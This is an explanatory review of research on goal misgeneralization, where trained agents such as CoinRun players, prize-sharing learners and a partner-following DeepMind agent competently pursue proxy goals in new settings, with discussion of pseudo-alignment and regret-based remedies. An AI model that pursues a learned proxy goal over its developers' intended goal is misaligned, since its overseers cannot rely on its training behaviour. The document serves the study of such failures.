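# When learned cooperation fails to transfer: goal misgeneralization in multi-agent learners

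## Background: cooperation by learning, and learning the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI agent that did well in training stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The best-known demonstrations involve a single agent in a simple video game. A related problem arises when several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. They often learn to cooperate, for instance by leaving each other a share of some resource or by hunting together, but the cooperation often stops when the map, the partners or the payoffs change. This can happen for different reasons, and distinguishing them requires some terms from machine learning and game theory.

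### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from a numerical reward. At each step it observes the state of its environment, or part of it, and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, usually a trained neural network. At the start the agent acts more or less at random, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more frequent. The quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is the expected return, the average over all chance events of

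r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward.

One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one to keep exploring. The designer supplies a reward, and training produces a policy that earned it in the states the agent visited, but no step of the procedure specifies a goal.

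### Several learners in one game

A Markov game extends the scheme to several agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and one reward function per agent. Each agent has its own policy, but its return depends on everyone's policies. In the simplest arrangement, every agent runs its own learning algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Since the others are learning too, the environment keeps changing, and each agent ends up with a policy fitted to the partners it happened to train with.

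If the reward functions are identical, the game is a common-payoff game. Two robots that carry a table and earn the same reward when it arrives have no conflict of interest, so they can fail only because they lack skill or coordination. In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if everyone does so. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual test for two players who can each cooperate or defect. Let R be the payoff to each when both cooperate, P the payoff to each when both defect, S the payoff to a lone cooperator and T the payoff to a lone defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, has both motives.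 The Stag Hunt, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, has only fear, because a player who could count on the partner to cooperate would have no reason to defect.

In these payoff tables, cooperation is a single move. In a game that lasts a thousand steps, no single action amounts to cooperating, and Leibo and colleagues, then at DeepMind, argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of individual actions. They measured some aspect of each policy's behaviour over whole episodes and used thresholds to class policies as cooperative or defecting. They then played the two classes against each other, used the average returns as R, P, S and T, and checked whether these values satisfied the inequalities.

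In the game Gathering, two players collect apples, worth one point each, and can fire a beam. Two hits remove a player for a while, which earns the shooter no points but lets it collect apples alone. The measure of defection was how often a player fired. After 40 million steps of training, policies from environments with scarce apples were highly aggressive, while those from environments with plentiful apples were much less so, although the learning rule was the same. Where apples grew back faster than one player could pick them, a player gained nothing by removing the other, and the agents stayed peaceful. A low firing rate there is weak evidence of concern for the other player, since a policy that ignored the other player could have produced it too.

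The measure also partly reflects skill. Leibo and colleagues compared larger and smaller neural networks in Gathering and in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase prey and earn a larger reward if both are close by at the capture. Larger networks made the agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They suggest that the hard thing to learn in Gathering is aiming a beam at a moving rival, while in Wolfpack it is staying coordinated with a partner. An agent may therefore fail to cooperate because it lacks the skill, and its payoffs alone will not show this.

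### Other partners and other places

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from changing whom an agent plays with. In self-play, an agent is trained or tested with copies of itself, while in cross-play it is tested with partners from a separate training run. For example, two agents who meet in a corridor can pass if both step to their own left or if both step to their own right. Agents trained in self-play will settle on one of these conventions, and chance may decide which. An agent from a "left" run will then collide with one from a "right" run, although neither ever collided in self-play. If the two share a payoff, selfishness cannot be the cause, because neither gains from the collision. In a social dilemma, the same drop in score is harder to interpret, because exploitation could cause it as well as mismatched conventions.

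Zero-shot transfer is an agent's performance in a new environment, or with new partners, without further training. If the agent kept learning, it might learn to cooperate from scratch, and its score would then reflect the learning algorithm and the new environment more than what it had learned before.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of an agent that learned the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a single-agent platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well trained agents perform on levels they have not seen. A program generates the levels and can produce as many new ones as needed. In each level, the agent starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

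In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random, reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "get to the end" called for the same behaviour, so both goals earned the same reward.

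How often such an agent collects the coin is a poor measure of its goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but the same work shows an agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested this more cleanly in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, because it had been hitting coins by accident on its way to the right.

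The agent may not even have learned to "get to the end". In a 2022 version of their study, Koch and colleagues looked separately at the two parts of the trained network, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases. The part that chose actions had learned something closer to "move right". The two parts had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, and the difference would never have shown up on ordinary levels.

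Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels, and counted how often the trained agents missed the coin and ran to the end. The error became rarer as the share rose, with most of the drop between 0 and 2 per cent, where it fell by about two thirds. Shah and colleagues got a similar effect by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, after which their agents found coins anywhere.

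Later work suggests that the 2 per cent figure is specific to CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid worlds in which a mouse searches a maze. They varied α, the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. About 1 per cent of such levels was enough in one world, while the other two needed around 10 per cent. Their theory explains why there should be a threshold. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once a policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on levels where the two goals agree and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with that policy.

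As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels, favouring those where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have earned. Rare levels that expose the wrong goal then come up more often. In most of their tests, this worked even when such levels were too rare for ordinary training to succeed. It failed when they were too rare for the adversary to find, and in the most complex of the three worlds, one version did worse than ordinary training.

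None of this predicts which goal an agent will learn when the training levels leave it open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, some of them on two different targets in turn. They then offered each agent pairs of objects it had never had to choose between. A single score for each object predicted which one the agent favoured in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. In 2021, Koch and colleagues had instead seen colour matter more than shape, when an agent trained on a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. These results suggest that an agent's behaviour in new settings can be orderly and still depend on details of the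 training that nobody chose with the goal in mind.

### Two definitions, and a different kind of failure

The coin example is still the standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it. What it illustrates depends on how the failure is defined. Koch and colleagues define it in terms of reward. An agent trained to maximise a reward R fails in this way if it earns little R in a changed environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different objective" R′. They first called this an objective robustness failure. The 2022 version of their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah.

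The word "appears" is hard to define here. Koch and colleagues attribute an objective to an agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not the network represents that objective internally. The 2022 version makes this more exact by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. In one, the agent was pursuing a goal from a given list, and in the other, it was a device that mapped observations to actions by a fixed rule. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that scripted paths to the place where the target used to be were goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for paths from a policy that had memorised one route and was lost elsewhere. According to the 2022 version, the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and the method does not naturally fit systems of several agents.

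Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that would cover any learning system, including language models trained without a reward. Under their definition, a system's goal has misgeneralized if, in a new situation, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. They provisionally call a system capable if it needs only a little tuning, such as brief extra training, to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

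The reward-based wording does not include the capability requirement. Suppose a coin sits on a ledge that an agent can reach only with a kind of jump it never learned. The agent competently runs past the coin to the end of the level and earns little reward. This arguably counts as goal misgeneralization under Koch and colleagues' wording, but Shah and colleagues would class it as a capability failure, in which an agent does badly because it can no longer act competently towards the goal in question.

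Clearer capability failures are easy to produce. Langosco and colleagues produced one in CoinRun by changing the image contrast. Shah and colleagues flipped a different agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. With its normal view, the same agent followed a misleading partner quite skilfully past one wrong target after another.

An agent can also learn a goal that is only partly wrong. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. Its training episodes lasted only 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples, though it still collected some. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly as intended.

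The distinction between the two kinds of failure matters a good deal for cooperation. A wolf that cannot find its partner on a larger map hunts alone, and so does a wolf whose policy favours hunting alone, so you could not tell them apart by score. Both definitions also presuppose an intended goal, and it is not obvious that they fit agents whose only reward was their own payoff.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for the situation underlying all these cases, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. Cooperation is especially prone to this ambiguity. Suppose two agents have shared an orchard peacefully for millions of steps. Each may have a policy that responds to how its actions affect the other's payoff, even when that lowers its own payoff. Or it may hold back only as long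 as the other does, which is reciprocity and can be entirely self-interested. It may also have learned a route between the trees that happens to keep the two apart, an environment-bound habit that will be useless if the trees are moved. All of these can earn the same score in that orchard, so if the agents stop cooperating elsewhere, their training score may not show what they had learned.

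## Four explanations of failed transfer, and which of them is goal misgeneralization

When agents that cooperated in training stop cooperating elsewhere, at least four explanations are possible. The agents may have lost competence, so that on the new map they can no longer find the apples, let alone share them. They may have been self-interested throughout, and cooperated only because doing so earned them more reward. They may have learned a habit that worked only in the old environment. Or they may still have the others' welfare as a goal, but follow a convention that their new partners do not share.

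The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of actions and one that scores them. Better predictions will help if the predictions are poor, but if the scoring is wrong they can make things worse, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, more practice on a large map should help two wolves that keep losing each other, but it will make a selfish wolf better at hunting alone.

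### How each can arise

Self-interest alone can produce stable cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents only on their own payoff in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple opponent defined by five numbers: its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms.

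Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to work out, within a single game, whom it was facing and how best to respond. This made it exploitable, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, although no agent's reward included its partner's payoff. When the experimenters removed the simple opponents, or told the agents at the start whom they were playing, training ended in mutual defection. These were separate training runs, not tests of transfer, but they show how much the cooperation depended on the mix of opponents.

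An agent can form habits because its own behaviour limits what it sees. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. An agent that always takes the same paths meets only the states along them, and in those states an irrelevant feature can perfectly predict the right action. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes the result as a shortcut that works only on the agent's usual trajectories, and distinguishes this from the better-known problem of a changed environment. Even if the map and the rules stay the same, the shortcut fails once something pushes the agent off its path. With several agents, one unusual move by a partner could do that.

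Agents can learn a convention along with concern for others. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), each agent's training reward reflected a target for how rewards should be divided between itself and the group. In one game, where agents could exhaust the resources, those with more generous targets were more likely to leave the local stock intact, and they also kept more distance from the others. An observer who measured only the spacing could not have told whether it came from concern or from a habit of movement.

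### A weight on others' rewards

Concern for others is easier to discuss as a formula. Agent i has concern of weight w if it maximises

rᵢ + w × (the sum of all other agents' rewards)

where rᵢ is its own reward. With w = 0 the agent is purely selfish. With w = 1 it counts everyone else's reward as much as its own, so it maximises the group's total.

Several papers use this idea on different scales. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) gives each of two players the reward (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ. Dividing by 1 − α gives w = α/(1 − α), so the paper's "fully prosocial" agent, with α = 0.5, has w = 1. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) gives each of two agents either its own reward or the plain sum of both, which is w = 0 or w = 1. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each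 of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so w = (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)), which is 1 when s = 1/n.

The 2025 paper applies its scale to games, defining a game's self-interest level as the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Against a cooperator, an agent with weight w values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 4. Against a defector, the values are 4w and 1 + w. In both cases, cooperating is at least as good once w reaches 1/3, which corresponds to s = 3/4. An agent with w = 0.2 gives its partner's payoff some weight but still defects in this game.

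The formula can describe either the reward that designers train an agent on or how the trained agent behaves. The weight in the reward may differ from the weight that describes the agent's behavior.

### The prize

A small invented game shows how agents with different weights can look the same in training. A learner and a partner play many rounds, with one prize in each. The learner either takes the prize or leaves it for the partner. In training the prize is worth 4 to either of them. Odd rounds are the learner's turn. If the learner takes the prize on an even round, the partner spoils the next three rounds, so neither of them gets anything in those rounds.

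For a caring agent with w = 1, the total is 4 per round whoever gets the prize, and each spoiled round loses that 4, so the agent never takes out of turn. On its own turns it is indifferent, so alternating is one of its best policies. With w slightly below 1, alternating would be its only best policy.

A selfish agent could gain 4 by taking out of turn, but it would lose 8, because two of the three spoiled rounds would have been its own. If it discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, the loss is 4γ + 4γ³, which exceeds 4 when γ is above about 0.68. A selfish agent with γ above that threshold therefore alternates too.

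The third agent simply takes the prize on odd rounds, whatever the payoffs. All three earn 2 per round, and so do their partners.

In Test 1 the prize is worth 1 to the learner and 10 to the partner. The caring agent now leaves every prize. The selfish agent still takes its turns, because 1 is better than nothing, and still respects the partner's turns, because taking a prize out of turn would gain it 1 but lose it 2 through spoiling. Test 2 keeps these payoffs but removes the spoiling, so the selfish agent takes everything. The table gives the joint payoff per round, with the learner's share in brackets.

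| Agent | Training | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring (w = 1) | 4 (2) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |
| Selfish, far-sighted | 4 (2) | 5.5 (0.5) | 1 (1) |
| Takes on odd rounds | 4 (2) | 5.5 (0.5) | 5.5 (0.5) |

Test 1 separates the caring agent from the other two, and only Test 2 separates those two from each other. A perfect score of 10 does not establish that w = 1, because an agent leaves a prize worth 1 to itself and 10 to its partner whenever w is above 0.1. To find w more exactly, an experimenter would have to vary the ratio of the two values until the agent switches between leaving the prize and taking it.

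The table also applies only if the learner knows what has changed. A selfish agent that does not know the spoiling has ended will keep alternating and score 5.5 in Test 2, the same as the agent with the habit. Similarly, the partner's valuation was always 4, so training gave a neural network no incentive to learn to read it. An agent that ignores a valuation of 10 may not have detected it.

The habit can fail even without a test. Suppose the partner decides whose turn it is by who took the last prize, not by the round number. A learner that counts rounds does as well as one that tracks the last prize, as long as nobody misses a turn. After one missed turn, the learner that counts rounds is wrong about whose turn it is for the rest of the game, although the rules haven't changed.

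Illustrating the convention explanation takes a slightly different game, in which both players choose whether to reach for the prize, and it is lost if both reach or both hold back. Two caring agents from one training run might learn to take turns, with one reaching on odd rounds and the other on even rounds. If the first agent then plays with an agent from another run that also reaches on odd rounds, the joint payoff drops from 4 to 0, even though both agents still have w = 1.

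### When defection is what training rewarded

Suppose the designers trained the learner on its own payoff, and it became the far-sighted selfish agent. In Test 2 it takes every prize and earns 1 per round, the most its reward allows. The partner, who used to earn 2 per round, now gets nothing, and anyone who had watched the two alternate would say that the cooperation had failed to transfer. But the learner is pursuing exactly the goal its training rewarded, which is the main objection to calling such failures goal misgeneralization. The objection is correct under both of the usual definitions.

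Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a wrongly chosen reward by the agent's score on the training reward. In both cases the agent behaves in an unintended way, but it scores highly if the designers chose the wrong reward and poorly if its goal has misgeneralized, because it is then pursuing something else. Shah and colleagues reach the same result by separating three objectives: what the designers wish for, what they reward, and what the agent's behaviour reveals. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the reward and the behaviour. If designers wished for cooperation but rewarded individual payoff, the gap is between the wish and the reward, and the agent's behaviour matches the reward.

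This failure still seems to be a case of reward misspecification, although one could argue that the designers expressed what they wanted through both the reward and an environment in which selfish agents would find it worthwhile to cooperate. Langosco and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a designer rewards a proxy that gives good results in training and bad ones elsewhere. They class it as a misspecified reward even though the failure looks much like goal misgeneralization. That seems right because the two problems need different remedies. Here, more varied training on the same reward would only teach the learner more about when defection earns more reward.

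By the same reasoning, if training on individual payoff had somehow produced the caring agent, that agent's goal would have misgeneralized, even though most people would be glad to have it as a partner. In Test 1, it would give away every prize and earn 0 where 0.5 was available. It would be competent, but it would do badly on its training reward and appear to maximise something else.

Now suppose the training reward is the total payoff (w = 1). The caring agent generalizes as intended. The selfish agent competently collects prizes for itself, but earns a joint payoff of only 5.5 in Test 1 and 1 in Test 2, out of a possible 10 in each. This is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, and the agent behaves exactly like the one trained on its own payoff in both tests.

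Designers may use a shared reward without wanting generosity. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed that making an agent prosocial in a Stag Hunt can raise that agent's own long-run payoff. Suppose hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone gives −2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 3/4 likely to hunt. For an agent with w = 1 the threshold is 3/8, so it risks hunting more often, which gives both agents more chances to learn to hunt together. In their simulations of the two-player game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. A designer might therefore train an agent on the total reward only to raise that agent's own payoff. If the agent later gives away every prize in Test 1, it is following its reward, and the designer has the opposite specification problem, a reward that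 favors more generosity than the designer wanted.

The two definitions disagree when competence is in doubt, as with the coin on the ledge. Suppose the learner was trained on the total and keeps taking its turns in Test 1 because it never learned to read the partner's valuation. The reward-based definition arguably covers this case, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure if learning to read the valuation takes about as long as training from scratch.

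Habits also raise the question of how much can count as a goal. *CoinRun* has a more formal condition than either of these definitions. There must be some reward R′ such that the policy acts like a maximiser of R′ both in training and in the test, but like a maximiser of the true reward only in training. Such an R′ is easy to construct. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) construct one for any policy that picks a single action in each state, which gives 1 for that action and 0 for any other. A policy that takes prizes on odd rounds therefore maximises a reward for taking prizes on odd rounds, and a policy that gets stuck in a corner maximises a reward for getting stuck there. The condition has to limit R′ in some way, or every mistake would count as pursuing a goal.

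Langosco and colleagues consider only goals on a list drawn up in advance. Shah and colleagues looked for examples in which the agent does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task. The habitual agent's behaviour fits both "share the prizes equally", which might count as such a task, and "act on odd rounds", which hardly does. Its case is borderline under either approach, and a tester would need to find out what the agent does when sharing equally and acting on odd rounds call for different actions.

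Mismatched conventions fit the definitions worst. The caring agent that collides with a new partner earns nothing on the intended goal. A little practice with that partner would probably fix the problem, so the agent is capable by Shah and colleagues' standard, and its behaviour is consistent with the goal of taking odd rounds. Read literally, the definition could therefore count this as goal misgeneralization. But if the agent went back to its old partner, and the prize was now worth 10 to that partner, the agent would give up its own turns, provided the partner could adjust. The collision also disappears, without any change in the agent, if the new partner happens to use even rounds. The problem is a mismatch between two policies, and it would be misleading to blame the goal of either.

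### What "internalized" can mean

In its strongest sense, "internalized" concern for others refers to something inside the agent's network. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, discuss learned models that search for the best option according to their own objective. They call such a model robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the training reward everywhere, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on past training data. In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and we could tell which by testing it in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

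An agent that had internalized concern in this sense would represent its partner's payoff and use it to choose between plans. Behaviour alone cannot establish that an agent does this, and neither definition of goal misgeneralization requires it to.

Even the weaker question of which goal best explains the behaviour has no unique answer without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into a policy. They show that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The agent that leaves every prize in Test 1 may value the total and plan well. It may equally want the total to be as low as possible, but plan so badly that it always picks the worst action for that goal. Or it may want nothing and have a planner that outputs this policy whatever the reward.

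Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. They argue that the pair with both reward and planner reversed is about as simple as the sensible pair, and that some of the empty explanations are simpler. More observation does not help either, since the result holds even for someone who knows the whole policy. Solving the problem requires assumptions about how the agent plans.

Such an assumption makes the problem much more tractable. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour in several environments. It separates trivial ambiguity, such as the scale of the reward, from ambiguity that remains because two rewards would explain the behaviour equally well in every environment observed so far. Well-chosen environments remove the second kind, and the number needed grows only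 logarithmically with the precision required. In the prize game, a competent agent leaves a prize worth a to itself and b to its partner when the weight w exceeds a/b. If w lies between 0 and 1, choosing each ratio to halve the range of values still possible would determine w to within 1/1000 in ten steps.

This suggests a behavioural definition of "internalized". An agent has internalized concern to the extent that a single weight w, estimated in some environments, predicts its choices in others, including choices that leave it worse off. Brown and Young applied a comparable test when they predicted their agents' choices from a single score for each object. An agent with erratic or circular preferences would fail their test. The agent that takes on odd-numbered rounds would fail the test for w, because its choices do not vary with a/b.

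Brown and Young found that when two successive training goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the agent's final preference. Each agent was alone in its maze, so it remains open whether concern for a partner generalizes as smoothly as a preference for crosses.

### When training rarely separates the goals

If the training reward does include others, the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggests why a selfish policy could still survive training. They prove that a single agent can end training with a proxy goal if "distinguishing" levels, which separate that goal from the true one, are rare enough.

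In the prize game, let the reward be the joint payoff divided by 10, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let a share α of training games be like Test 2. The selfish policy earns the maximum reward in the ordinary games but only 0.1 out of a possible 1 in games like Test 2, so its average loss is 0.9α. If training accepts any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum, it accepts the selfish policy whenever α is below about 1.1 per cent. If every game after training is like Test 2, the average loss rises to 0.9.

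The policy that training finds, among the acceptable ones, depends on what the network learns most easily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw this in a maze where a mouse should go to the cheese, not a dish. The mouse's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in one. When they reduced the dish to one layer, ordinary training became fairly robust even if mazes that separated the dish from the cheese were rare.

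They propose a remedy in which an adversary selects the games with the largest regret, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable return, and training minimises this worst case. Against the selfish policy, the adversary would always choose games like Test 2, however rare they were to begin with, because regret is 0.9 in those games and zero in ordinary ones.

The second theorem follows because, if a policy can see which environment it is in, some policy is best in all of them and has zero regret everywhere. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of environments, including whatever mix it meets later. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best on every possible mix is an approximate solution to the regret problem.

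The adversary has to select games for high regret, not just low reward. If some games have a worthless prize, every policy earns nothing in them, so an adversary that selects for low reward will choose those games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a low-reward adversary in a maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner. For most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary stored had no path to the cheese, and the agents failed to become competent at anything.

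The adversary did much better with regret as its criterion. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, a share at which ordinary training failed. The strongest version could edit stored levels and had access to the highest achievable score in each. It generalized correctly in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. At a share of zero, it had no distinguishing levels to amplify unless the experimenters allowed edits that created them. In the dish world, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

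Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the failures concerned goals. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels, and on the distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy.

The weak point was the estimate of regret. Outside a test world, nobody knows the best achievable score, so a practical version uses the best score the agent has reached on that level. In the third world, where the mouse collected keys to open chests, the distinguishing levels had few chests, and the agent rarely reached a high score on them by chance. The best recorded score was therefore too low, so the estimated regret was small and the adversary passed over those levels. This is probably why the version with editing did worse than ordinary training there.

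Regret training can help cooperation only if the reward is right in the environments that the adversary finds. If the learner's reward is its own payoff, alternating lowers that reward most in games like Test 2, and regret training would teach the learner to take every prize.

The policy must also be able to observe which environment it is in, and it cannot observe a partner's convention before play begins. No policy can make the right first move against both a partner that takes odd rounds and one that takes even rounds, so some regret is unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend a weaker form of their guarantee to such cases. Once the regret in another game is below the unavoidable amount, training need not reduce it further. For example, if uncertainty about conventions causes a regret of at least 0.05, a selfish lapse that causes a regret of 0.04 in another game can remain after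 training.

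## An agent that learned to follow its partner instead of finding the targets

An early documented case of goal misgeneralization in a social setting involves an agent that DeepMind trained to learn from other players in its world. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) call this skill cultural transmission in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. An agent that has it can copy how another player does a task and still do the task after that player has gone. When Shah and colleagues paired the agent with a partner that led it to the wrong places later that year, the agent followed the partner.

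### The spheres

The world is a square of simulated terrain, 16 to 37 metres on a side, with bumps, obstacles and a few coloured spheres. Players earn points by entering the spheres in a cyclic order, forwards or backwards. The program draws a new order at random for each episode and does not reveal it. The first sphere a player enters in an episode always gives +1. After that, each correct sphere gives +1 and each incorrect one gives −1. After a mistake, the player continues as if it had just entered its first sphere. The agent observes its own past reward, so it has the information to tell whether the last sphere was correct.

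In training, a scripted expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order. The bot disappears at random moments and may reappear later in the same episode. The agent's reward depends only on its own visits to the spheres. A second training signal makes the network predict where the bot is, which helps the agent keep track of the bot but doesn't reward it for staying close.

The task is hard without a bot to watch. Five spheres allow 12 cycles, so a guess is right one time in 12, and agents that trained with no expert learned to avoid the spheres. The penalty is also part of the reason agents rely on others. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a simpler grid version of the game and found that agents did not learn to rely on others when exploring carried no penalty. With a large penalty, agents prone to mistakes avoided every sphere after the first.

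### Why following earned full reward

An agent that follows the expert bot enters the same first sphere and gets +1. The bot always goes to the correct next sphere, so the agent also gets +1 at each sphere after that. Arriving second doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the bot doesn't use the spheres up. After one lap the agent has visited every sphere in order, and if the bot disappears, the agent can repeat the lap from memory.

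An agent could instead treat the bot only as evidence about the order and check that evidence against its own reward. If the bot is always right, checking never changes what the agent does. This agent then earns the same reward as one that simply follows the bot, so training does not favor learning to check.

The team's choice of training tasks also favoured reliance on the bot. In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent first learned to move around, then to follow, then to remember the route. Finally it learned to find the order by itself, trying spheres and using the reward to work out which cycle was correct. By then it no longer needed the bot. The best agent, which trained on harder and more varied tasks, did not reach this last stage, and the reason lies in how the team measured progress:

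CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert bot's score, and the three A's are the agent's scores with the bot present for the whole episode, for none of it, and for the first half. An agent that does equally well alone gets about 0, a pure follower gets 0.75, and a follower that also remembers the route gets about 1. An automatic procedure kept the measure between about 0.75 and 0.85 by widening the range of tasks when it rose above an upper threshold and narrowing the range when it fell below a lower one. The reward contained no term for following, but the procedure kept the agent on tasks where it depended on the bot. The finished agent could not solve the task without the bot.

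### Partners that lead the wrong way

Shah and colleagues tested this agent in worlds 32 metres on a side, with obstacles and five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each type of partner. They stopped the partner from disappearing and compared three bots: the expert, a random bot, and an "anti-expert" that always heads for an incorrect next sphere. They report that the agent did about as well as the expert when partnered with it. The agent also followed the other two bots, and with the anti-expert it scored far worse than a random policy. Acting at random or doing nothing usually scores 0 or 1.

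Under the scoring rules, following can be much worse than doing nothing. An agent that copies the anti-expert exactly gets +1 for the first sphere and −1 for every later one, so its total after k spheres is 2 − k. After ten spheres it has −8, while an agent that copies the expert would have +10.

The agent could have done better by leaving the anti-expert and going to another sphere at random. After a mistake, either neighbour of the current sphere in the cycle counts as correct. With five spheres, these are two of the other four, so a random choice would be right half the time. Shah and colleagues wanted the agent to follow its partner until the first penalty and then explore to find the correct order.

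### Could the agent have done otherwise?

With the anti-expert, the agent still steered around obstacles and reached one sphere after another, whereas it broke down when its view was upside down. Its score far below zero is evidence of skill, because an agent that stumbled around would not reach enough wrong spheres to lose so many points.

Shah and colleagues add that the agent observes its rewards, so it is "straightforward in principle" for it to detect the mistake. This shows that the agent had the information, but not that it had the skill to use it. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that skill too, and this agent could not find the correct order alone. One could therefore call the result a capability failure, because the agent had never learned to experiment and could only follow its partner.

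An episode in the 2022 paper by Bhoopchand and colleagues is better evidence against this objection than the anti-expert test. The bot walked the correct route for 900 steps, then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent followed it. In other tests, the bot disappeared after demonstrating the correct route, and the agent kept walking that route for several more periods of 900 steps. The agent could therefore remember the order and carry it out alone, but it did not do so while the bot was in view and heading elsewhere. The switch appears in only one plotted episode, but lack of skill is a poor explanation for the agent's behavior there.

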